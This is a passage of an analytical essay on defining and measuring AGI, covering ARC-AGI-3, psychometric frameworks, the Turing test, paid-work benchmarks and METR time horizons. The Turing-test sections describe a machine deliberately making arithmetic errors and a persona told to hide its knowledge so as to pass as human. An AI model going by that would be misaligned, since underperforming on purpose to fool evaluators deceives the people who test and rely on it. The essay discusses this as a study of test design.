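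Action counts also don't measure how much of Astra's success came from prior knowledge. It had presumably been trained on text about thousands of video games, though many of the human testers had probably played some too. Prior exposure has affected ARC before. In 2025 the foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention it. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it can still learn what such games are usually like.

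The first half of the definition, "any skill a human can", covers far more than the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 could test, so passing could not have shown that a system was AGI, although failing could have shown that it was not. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents wrote research papers that earned clear rejections, which shows that models can still be weak at open-ended work that some people have learned to do.

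The test was still good evidence against the specific claim that AI models could not learn unfamiliar rules from little experience. It was worse at predicting what models could do elsewhere, which Chollet said in 2019 an ideal benchmark should do. The foundation suggests that AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures draw on the same abilities as the games, such as planning, memory and exploration. But GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics while scoring 7.8%, so its low score, at least with the standard harness, was a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

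The ARC Prize foundation designs each test to find what people still learn more easily than machines, and when machines catch up, it looks for something else. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's results on the first version of the test and announced ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles but the same 85% mark for the grand prize. Critics could say that the foundation keeps moving the goalposts, but its definition of AGI has not become stricter each time a model did well. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is consistent, but it is hard to tell when it has been met, because failing to think of such a task does not prove that none exists.

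ARC-AGI-4 may set a different standard from the first three versions, which used problems that ordinary people could solve without preparation. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027 to test the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Many people never invent anything, so unless the new tasks require only small, everyday inventions, the standard will have risen from what almost anyone can learn to what only a few people can create.

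## Definitions built on human ability tests

The ARC tests focus on one ability, working out unfamiliar rules. Psychologists test people on many others, from vocabulary to mentally rotating shapes, and have spent more than a century studying how these abilities are related. Two recent proposals for measuring progress towards AGI use this research to list what a general system should be able to do.

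### How psychologists find abilities in test scores

The idea of a general factor, which biologists look for in mice, comes from research on people. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on quite different ones. He suggested that a single general ability affected performance on all the tests, and called it *g*.

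Psychologists look for such hidden abilities with a method called factor analysis. In its simplest form, it assumes that each test score depends partly on *g* and partly on something peculiar to that test. A test's loading, λ, is its correlation with *g*. The correlation between any two tests i and j should then be

r_ij = λ_i · λ_j

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.72 with number series and 0.63 with picture memory, and the last two correlate 0.56 with each other. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variation that *g* accounts for, so here *g* accounts for 81%, 64% and 49%, about 65% on average. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the figure is typically 40–60% in real sets of tests.

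A single general factor, *g*, seldom accounts for all the correlations between tests. If it did, a reading test with a loading of 0.8 on *g* and a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.9 should correlate at 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). If the real correlation is 0.85, the two tests probably also share something narrower, such as knowledge of words. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a survey of decades of factor analyses and arranged the results in three levels. Later researchers combined this with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to produce the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model. It has *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities, such as memory span, at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). Most major intelligence tests now follow this model.

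Nobody has shown that *g* corresponds to any one thing in the brain. Test scores may instead correlate because every test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. Abilities may also help each other develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. On either account, *g* summarises test scores without causing them, much as a stock market index summarises share prices.

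### The standard of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the CHC model into a test for machines. Kevin McGrew, one of its 33 authors, is a psychologist who helped develop the model. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and treats 100% as AGI. Points for each domain below are out of ten.

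| Domain | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | top marks in US school exams in science, history and social science | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding typos, answering questions about a manual, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, competition algebra, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic puzzles, visual patterns, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
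| Working memory | rearranging a list, following a three-hour film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story or a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | naming uses for a pencil in a minute, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | spotting what is odd in a picture, mental rotation, drawing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, tapping back a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
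| Speed | reading, simple sums, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained were for seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for visual reasoning or for a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Neither model got any points for avoiding made-up facts, which required an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions without internet access.

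The tests are a list of tasks to grade by hand, not a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers and lets evaluators use better questions as they become available. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals.

The "well-educated adult" is also more accomplished than the phrase suggests. Full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus, and full marks on the visual patterns require scoring in the top 10% of people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just anyone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score below the level set for AGI.

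### A zero for long-term memory

In the long-term memory tests, an evaluator gives the system information and asks about it in a new session, usually after about 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The information might be a 3,000-word story with several plot lines, a limerick, an invented cipher or the hobbies of fictional people. In another test, a user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma, and the evaluator checks a week later whether it still does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts of this domain.

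A language model's parameters normally stay the same after training, so they store nothing from its conversations. Developers work around this by giving the model a long record to read each time or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness without removing it. Rereading a long record takes a lot of computation, and they doubt it can work for tasks that build up weeks of context.

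Whether this deserves a zero depends on whether the records a model can look up count as part of the system. We wouldn't say that a man who forgets every conversation has a good memory because he writes everything down. But a company that hires an assistant may not care whether the assistant remembers its preferences or looks them up. The dispute over ARC's harness raised the same question, and in that case the memory features made a large difference to how well models did.

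No complete scores seem to exist for any model released in 2026. The project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% is more than a year old, and at least part of it is probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on the card-sorting test, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare with ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own memory features. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, but nobody can check this without new scores.

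### Which average "general" calls for

The total is an equally weighted average of the ten domain scores. A system that scores 80% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 72%, which looks fairly close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0% because one score is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so strength in one should not make up for failure in another. Both means belong to a family with the formula

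M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

where the s values are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0, M_p approaches the geometric mean, and negative values of p penalise weak domains even more. Since no single value of p is obviously right, Fourati averages M_p over all values from −1 to 1.

| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Averaged over p |
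|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%.) GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%, even though it had a zero, because Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. With a true zero, the geometric mean would be 0% and the final score would drop from 24% to about 22%.

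The geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. In the example with nine scores of 80%, raising the tenth from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 52%. No memory test is accurate enough to justify that jump. The result also depends heavily on how the domains are divided. Earlier versions of the CHC model treated long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. If we merge them here, GPT-5 scores 20% for memory and its geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%, although the model hasn't changed. Its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%.

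Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because one could defend the higher figure by citing other tests on which GPT-5 did very well.

In ordinary use, a system isn't "general" if there are many things it can't do at all, so Fourati is right that 72% can be misleading. But a strict rule against gaps would exclude some people. Someone blind from birth would get 0% for visual processing, and so 0% overall on the geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. How much a gap matters depends on what the person or system can do in spite of it, which no formula can calculate from the ten scores alone. Dhar and colleagues include consistency as well as breadth in their idea of generality, which seems closer to ordinary usage than either mean. The sensible course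 is to report the score for every domain and, if a decision requires a pass mark, to set a minimum for each. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the whole profile, and warn that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia.

### Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, leaves out the total altogether. It also has a list of ten, but draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more broadly instead of adapting the CHC model. Eight of the faculties are building blocks:

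- **Perception** takes in information from images, sound or text.
- **Generation** produces text, speech or actions.
- **Attention** picks out what is relevant.
- **Learning** acquires new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory** stores and retrieves them.
- **Reasoning** draws valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition** is knowledge and control of one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions** include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches.

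The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Human psychology doesn't settle what belongs on the list, since the two schemes treat both speed and social cognition differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Google DeepMind leaves it off the list and proposes measuring it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Google DeepMind counts social cognition as a faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues divide it among several domains.

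The procedure has three steps:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones that an independent group has checked.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the population, but only people who have completed at least upper secondary education take part.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators report the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

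This improves on Hendrycks and colleagues' method by measuring people on the same tasks under the same conditions, instead of mixing exam grades, percentiles and published benchmark results. But Google DeepMind has illustrated it only with imaginary systems, and says good tests are still missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Google DeepMind says a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real situations. Most people would not meet this standard, because almost everyone is below the median on at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one person in 11 would be. The profile is therefore more useful for finding a system's weaknesses than for deciding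 whether it matches "a human".

### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of questions about historical events, which test a person's memory. If a system can search the internet, the same questions test how well it searches. Removing the search tool solves that problem, but it is harder to ensure that a model has not seen the questions in training or learned a pattern in the answers that no person would notice.

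Psychologists also use tests to infer abilities that they have not tested directly. This works only if the abilities are correlated, and in machines they may not be, as in McCarthy's example of repeating back a string of digits. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict people's results on other tests but may not do so for AI systems. The researchers therefore give reasoning no more weight than any other domain, and treat its tests as a direct measure of reasoning, not of overall intelligence.

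*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that CHC tests reveal nothing about what language models can do. In its experiments, all the models got 100% on a test of knowledge. The paper calculates that the chance of eight models all getting 50 questions right is about 1 in 10¹²⁰, and calls the result "measurement theatre". But the calculation assumes that each model had a 50% chance of getting each question right, so it shows only that the models were not guessing. Adults would all get 100% on a spelling test for six-year-olds, and although the test would be too easy to compare them, it would still show that they can spell the words.

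The objection is much stronger against the conclusions people draw from a test than against the test itself. If a model answers chemistry questions correctly even when someone rewords them, it can answer chemistry questions of that kind. We might conclude that a student with the same marks could also plan an experiment, but that doesn't follow for the model. To find out whether such conclusions hold for machines, researchers have to check which abilities occur together in them.

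### Looking for a general factor in language models

Several groups have done this by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, and most find one large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, in results from a public leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face. Scores on two tests that rely heavily on knowledge overlapped somewhat beyond what that factor explained, much as vocabulary and reading scores do in people.

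*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies with less tidy results. One, with 29 models, found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The other found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who conducted the second study, thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the models had in common. They found good evidence of learned knowledge but little of fluid reasoning.

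Krakauer's own analysis found the largest factor of all. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, it accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. However, these models were released over a period of rapid progress. If psychologists tested people aged three to 30, they would also find a very large general factor, because young children are worse than adults at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%. This is still large, but other factors also contribute to the pattern. Models learn from much the same text, and those with more computing power behind them tend to be better at many things.

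Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released afterwards, when developers began to train models specially for reasoning. This is plausible because models that specialise should differ in more than one way. But the last figure comes from only four models, and with so few, unrelated scores can easily produce a factor of that size. Krakauer accepts that there is too little data to confirm the change.

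Krakauer also saw a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but this result is partly a product of the arithmetic. After removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. When five tests have nearly equal loadings, as these did, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

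None of this shows that the models are general in the sense that matters for AGI. As with the mice, a general factor describes a group, not any one member. It would appear even if every model were poor at everything, as long as some were consistently less poor than others. It also can't reveal an ability that all the models lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a test on which every model scores zero has no variation to analyse. Krakauer thinks that claims to be approaching AGI should be about the correlations between benchmarks, but AGI would then describe how a group of systems differ rather than what a system can do.

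The studies answer part of the validity objection by showing that a model's result on one benchmark predicts its results on similar benchmarks fairly well. But most of these benchmarks consist of text questions, so the finding may not extend to seeing, hearing or remembering.

### Humans as the only agreed example

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their reliance on human psychology by calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". People are the only example that everyone in this debate accepts for the breadth that AGI is supposed to have, though some biologists would add apes or ravens. A century of research on people is also a better starting point for a list of abilities than the products AI companies sell. Google DeepMind similarly treats human abilities as a key reference point, but it expects to revise its list because some human faculties may not matter for machines,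 and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers.

This is a good reason to look for human abilities in machines, but not to require all of them. A concept can start from humans without including every human trait, which is much the same reason the circularity argument fails. For example, people need a good memory partly because they can't reread everything they have ever seen in a few seconds. A machine that could do this with little computation might have less need for a good memory.

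Researchers can find out which human abilities a machine needs. Google DeepMind says they still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks. Suppose two models were equally good at jobs that take an hour, but only the one that passed the long-term memory tests could manage jobs that take a month. That would be good evidence that the tests measure something that matters in machines as well as in people. If both models managed the longer jobs equally well, a score of zero on the memory tests would matter much less.

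## Tests of conversation, everyday tasks and paid work

Evaluators could set a month-long job directly instead of using memory tests that may predict who can manage it. Several well-known tests of AGI take this approach. They require a machine to do something people can do, such as keep up a conversation, make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or earn a wage, without specifying which abilities it would need. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares these and other proposals and concludes that researchers still have no generally accepted empirical test.

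### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". He thought it absurd to define them by ordinary usage, because an opinion poll could then settle the question. He replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

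In the version now known as the Turing test, a person and a machine both try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. The test defines a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. Turing thought that people who can't tell the two apart have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. The questions are written, which excludes looks and strength, qualities he considered irrelevant. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything, so the game was also an early test of generality.

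Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. People often treat this as the pass mark, though he offered it as a forecast.

Turing also saw that the game could be unfair to machines, because a machine might lose only by thinking very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but he thought it would not matter if someone built a machine that played well. In his sample conversation, the machine takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper he explains that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. So the test can reward a machine for hiding something it does better than people.

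### French's seagulls

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the Turing test detects specifically human intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that something can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes this test can fly, but helicopters, bats and most other birds fail. French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he objected that it could pass only by being intelligent in the way people are.

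He supported this with questions that draw on associations people never consciously learned. An interrogator might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" suits a teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. The interrogator asks a group of people the same questions beforehand and averages their ratings. The witness whose answers are closer to those averages is probably the human. These questions have little to do with intelligence, and someone who grew up speaking another language might also do badly on them.

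French thought a machine could answer such questions well only if it had experienced the world as people do. That now looks doubtful, because language models learn from human writing and pick up many of the associations in it. French suggested in 2012 that large collections of data about human life might let a machine pass. But this supports his main point about what the test measures, since a language model might pass because it learned from people, while a visitor from another planet would fail however clever it was. The circularity argument is much stronger against the imitation game than against most definitions, because the game tests only resemblance to a human.

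### The experiment with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The AI's replies arrived after a delay that imitated the time a person takes to read, think and type. The analysis covered 1,023 rounds.

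Some of the language models received only basic instructions and background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The figures show how often interrogators took each system for the human.

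| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system that nobody could distinguish from a person would score 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly higher in both groups, so interrogators picked it over the real person more often than not. They correctly identified the human in only 27% of its games, far below Turing's 70%. The low scores for ELIZA and GPT-4o show that the interrogators were not just guessing.

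The persona made a very large difference, and it included an instruction not to show wide knowledge. Turing's machine got a sum wrong for much the same reason. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

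Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks cannot explain the result, because in each game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. Their argument is correct but limited, since the median game had only eight messages, which is enough to judge someone's style and not much else. They conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and the data fit this conclusion well.

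A system can pass Turing's test by being good at casual chat, and Block's lookup-table machine could in principle pass without any intelligence. An intelligent system can also fail, for instance by admitting that it is a machine. Longer games with expert interrogators would be harder to pass through casual chat alone. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a much stricter version by 2029, in which three judges interview every candidate for two hours each. That bet is still open. A suitably instructed language model has been able to pass the five-minute version since early 2025.

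### A stranger's kitchen and a university degree

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested a test that needs no conversation. A robot enters an ordinary house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, recognise the coffee machine, and work out what its buttons do. The test fits a definition of intelligence as the ability to cope with unforeseen situations, and Chollet used it as an example of what he calls broad generalisation.

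Making coffee is only one task. A robot trained in thousands of kitchens might be able to make coffee in nearly all of them and still be unable to change a light bulb. But a system without a body fails the test however capable it is, which conflicts with Morris and colleagues' decision to leave physical tasks out of AGI.

Wozniak's test has no official rules, so it is hard to say exactly how close robots are to passing it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots could clean kitchens in homes it had never visited, and that another had made espresso for 13 hours with a professional machine. Together these abilities roughly cover what the test requires, but a single robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

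Ben Goertzel's robot student test requires more. The machine has to enrol at a university, take classes as the other students do and earn a degree. This comes closer to the transfer criterion, since a student has to learn several unfamiliar subjects from lectures, books and other people. A degree also takes years, so the machine would struggle if it couldn't remember what it had learned in earlier terms.

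A language model has been trained on the textbooks before the course begins, so its exam results are weak evidence that it can learn. In 2024 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers written by GPT-4 to online psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers did not suspect 94% of the submissions, and on average gave them higher grades than real students received. A fairer test would use a course on material that did not exist when the model was trained, but few degrees consist of such material.

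### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

A single task is easy to prepare for, so one alternative is to combine several that have little in common. At the end of 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage treat eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

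Nobody has published an official score. The right-hand column gives some evidence that bears on each task.

| Task, in brief | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without errors | GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 for working memory in 2025, in tests that included a long film |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | no decisive test |
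| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | GPT-5 got no points for avoiding made-up facts without internet access |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own memory features, and 70% with the standard harness |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | GPT-6.2 completed about 16% of one set of realistic legal tasks |
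| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | agents failed 75% of one group of difficult coding tasks at OpenAI |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | no widely accepted example |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | no widely accepted example |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | an OpenAI model found a proof, since checked by computer, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow |
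| Turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check | GPT-6 Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

The last task looks closest to done, though it requires AI to handle arbitrary proofs. Whether AI has completed the video game and Nobel-level discovery tasks is arguable, in the second case partly because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. If AI fails at both the book and the screenplay, it must complete all eight other tasks to reach the threshold, which is still some way off on this evidence.

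The list is varied, so it is hard to pass with one trick. But a company could use different systems for different tasks, and those systems together would not amount to one general system. AGI Society raises this problem about Navier–Stokes, where an unreleased model more capable than Astra found the proof and Astra only checked it.

The threshold is also too high for almost all people. Very few can write a prize-winning novel, and perhaps nobody has ever been able to do eight of the ten tasks. A machine that did eight would be extraordinary, but one that did five might be about as general as a person and more accomplished than almost anyone. The bet is more useful as a record of a disagreement between two people than as a definition of human-level AI.

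### Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, whose textbook had defined AI by tasks that normally require human intelligence, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test also measures progress, as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the machines have to do better than people, not just acceptably, but it is also looser because "most" could mean barely more than half. The charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs, hours or wages, or which humans the systems must outperform, though for paid work the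 natural comparison is with people who hold the job.

For many years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of the companies' partnership, which dates from 2019. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter would have been hard for a court to apply. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an unpublished agreement from 2023 set a more specific test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

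Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it is not a measure of intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody concluded that its advertising software was AGI. A general system might also earn its owner little if competitors with similar systems pushed prices down.

In October 2025, the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Independent verification made sense because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object. The announcement did not give the panel's criteria. The new terms made the verdict less important, because they gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI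 came sooner.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they stopped using it. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. A date and a cap are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Willison and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause.

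### GDPval

OpenAI's researchers have also tried to measure economically valuable work directly. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, built their test in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector they chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mostly of digital work. This gave 44 occupations, from lawyers to private detectives.
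3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design file. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.
4. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, produced work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

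GDPval is a much better guide to paid work than an exam, but a model could score 100% without meeting OpenAI's definition. The headline figure counts ties as successes, while the definition requires machines to outperform people. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so the occupations do not make up "most" work even if the non-digital parts of each job are included. Every occupation also has the same number of tasks, so private detectives count as much as software developers.

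The form of the tasks probably matters more. Each comes with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the model submits a single piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs people often have to find out what the task is. They left out work that depends on talking to others, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software, and they found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. A model that drafts contracts well from complete instructions might therefore still be unable to do a lawyer's job, which includes talking to clients.

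### Freelance projects

Tests built from freelance work come closer to a real transaction, because someone paid for each project. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, uses more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total. A model is credited with the fee for each job it completes. The score is an average over tasks weighted by market price, so a $10,000 feature counts 200 times as much as a $50 bug fix. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000.

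AI agents did much worse on a more varied set of projects. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had equalled or beaten professionals on about 39% of GDPval's tasks.

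Both tests are meant to measure paid work, and neither result is obviously wrong. The freelance projects are longer and involve more video and three-dimensional design, and a client who needs a finished animation can't use an incomplete one. The gap between the results shows how much the judgment that a machine can do most work depends on how someone divides work into tasks. Newer models have very probably improved on these scores, but a machine that can do many parts of a job may still be unable to complete the whole job.

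### How long a task an AI can finish

The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition calls for a different measurement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be before a model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. It expresses length in human time, so a two-hour task is one that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model works. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR has people do the tasks and records how long they take, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

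P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h / t)))

where t is the human time for a task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 32-hour tasks. If an employer needs it to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon falls to about an hour and 37 minutes.

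The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are particularly weak for long tasks because having people do them is expensive. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228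 tasks in January, but had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

A doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

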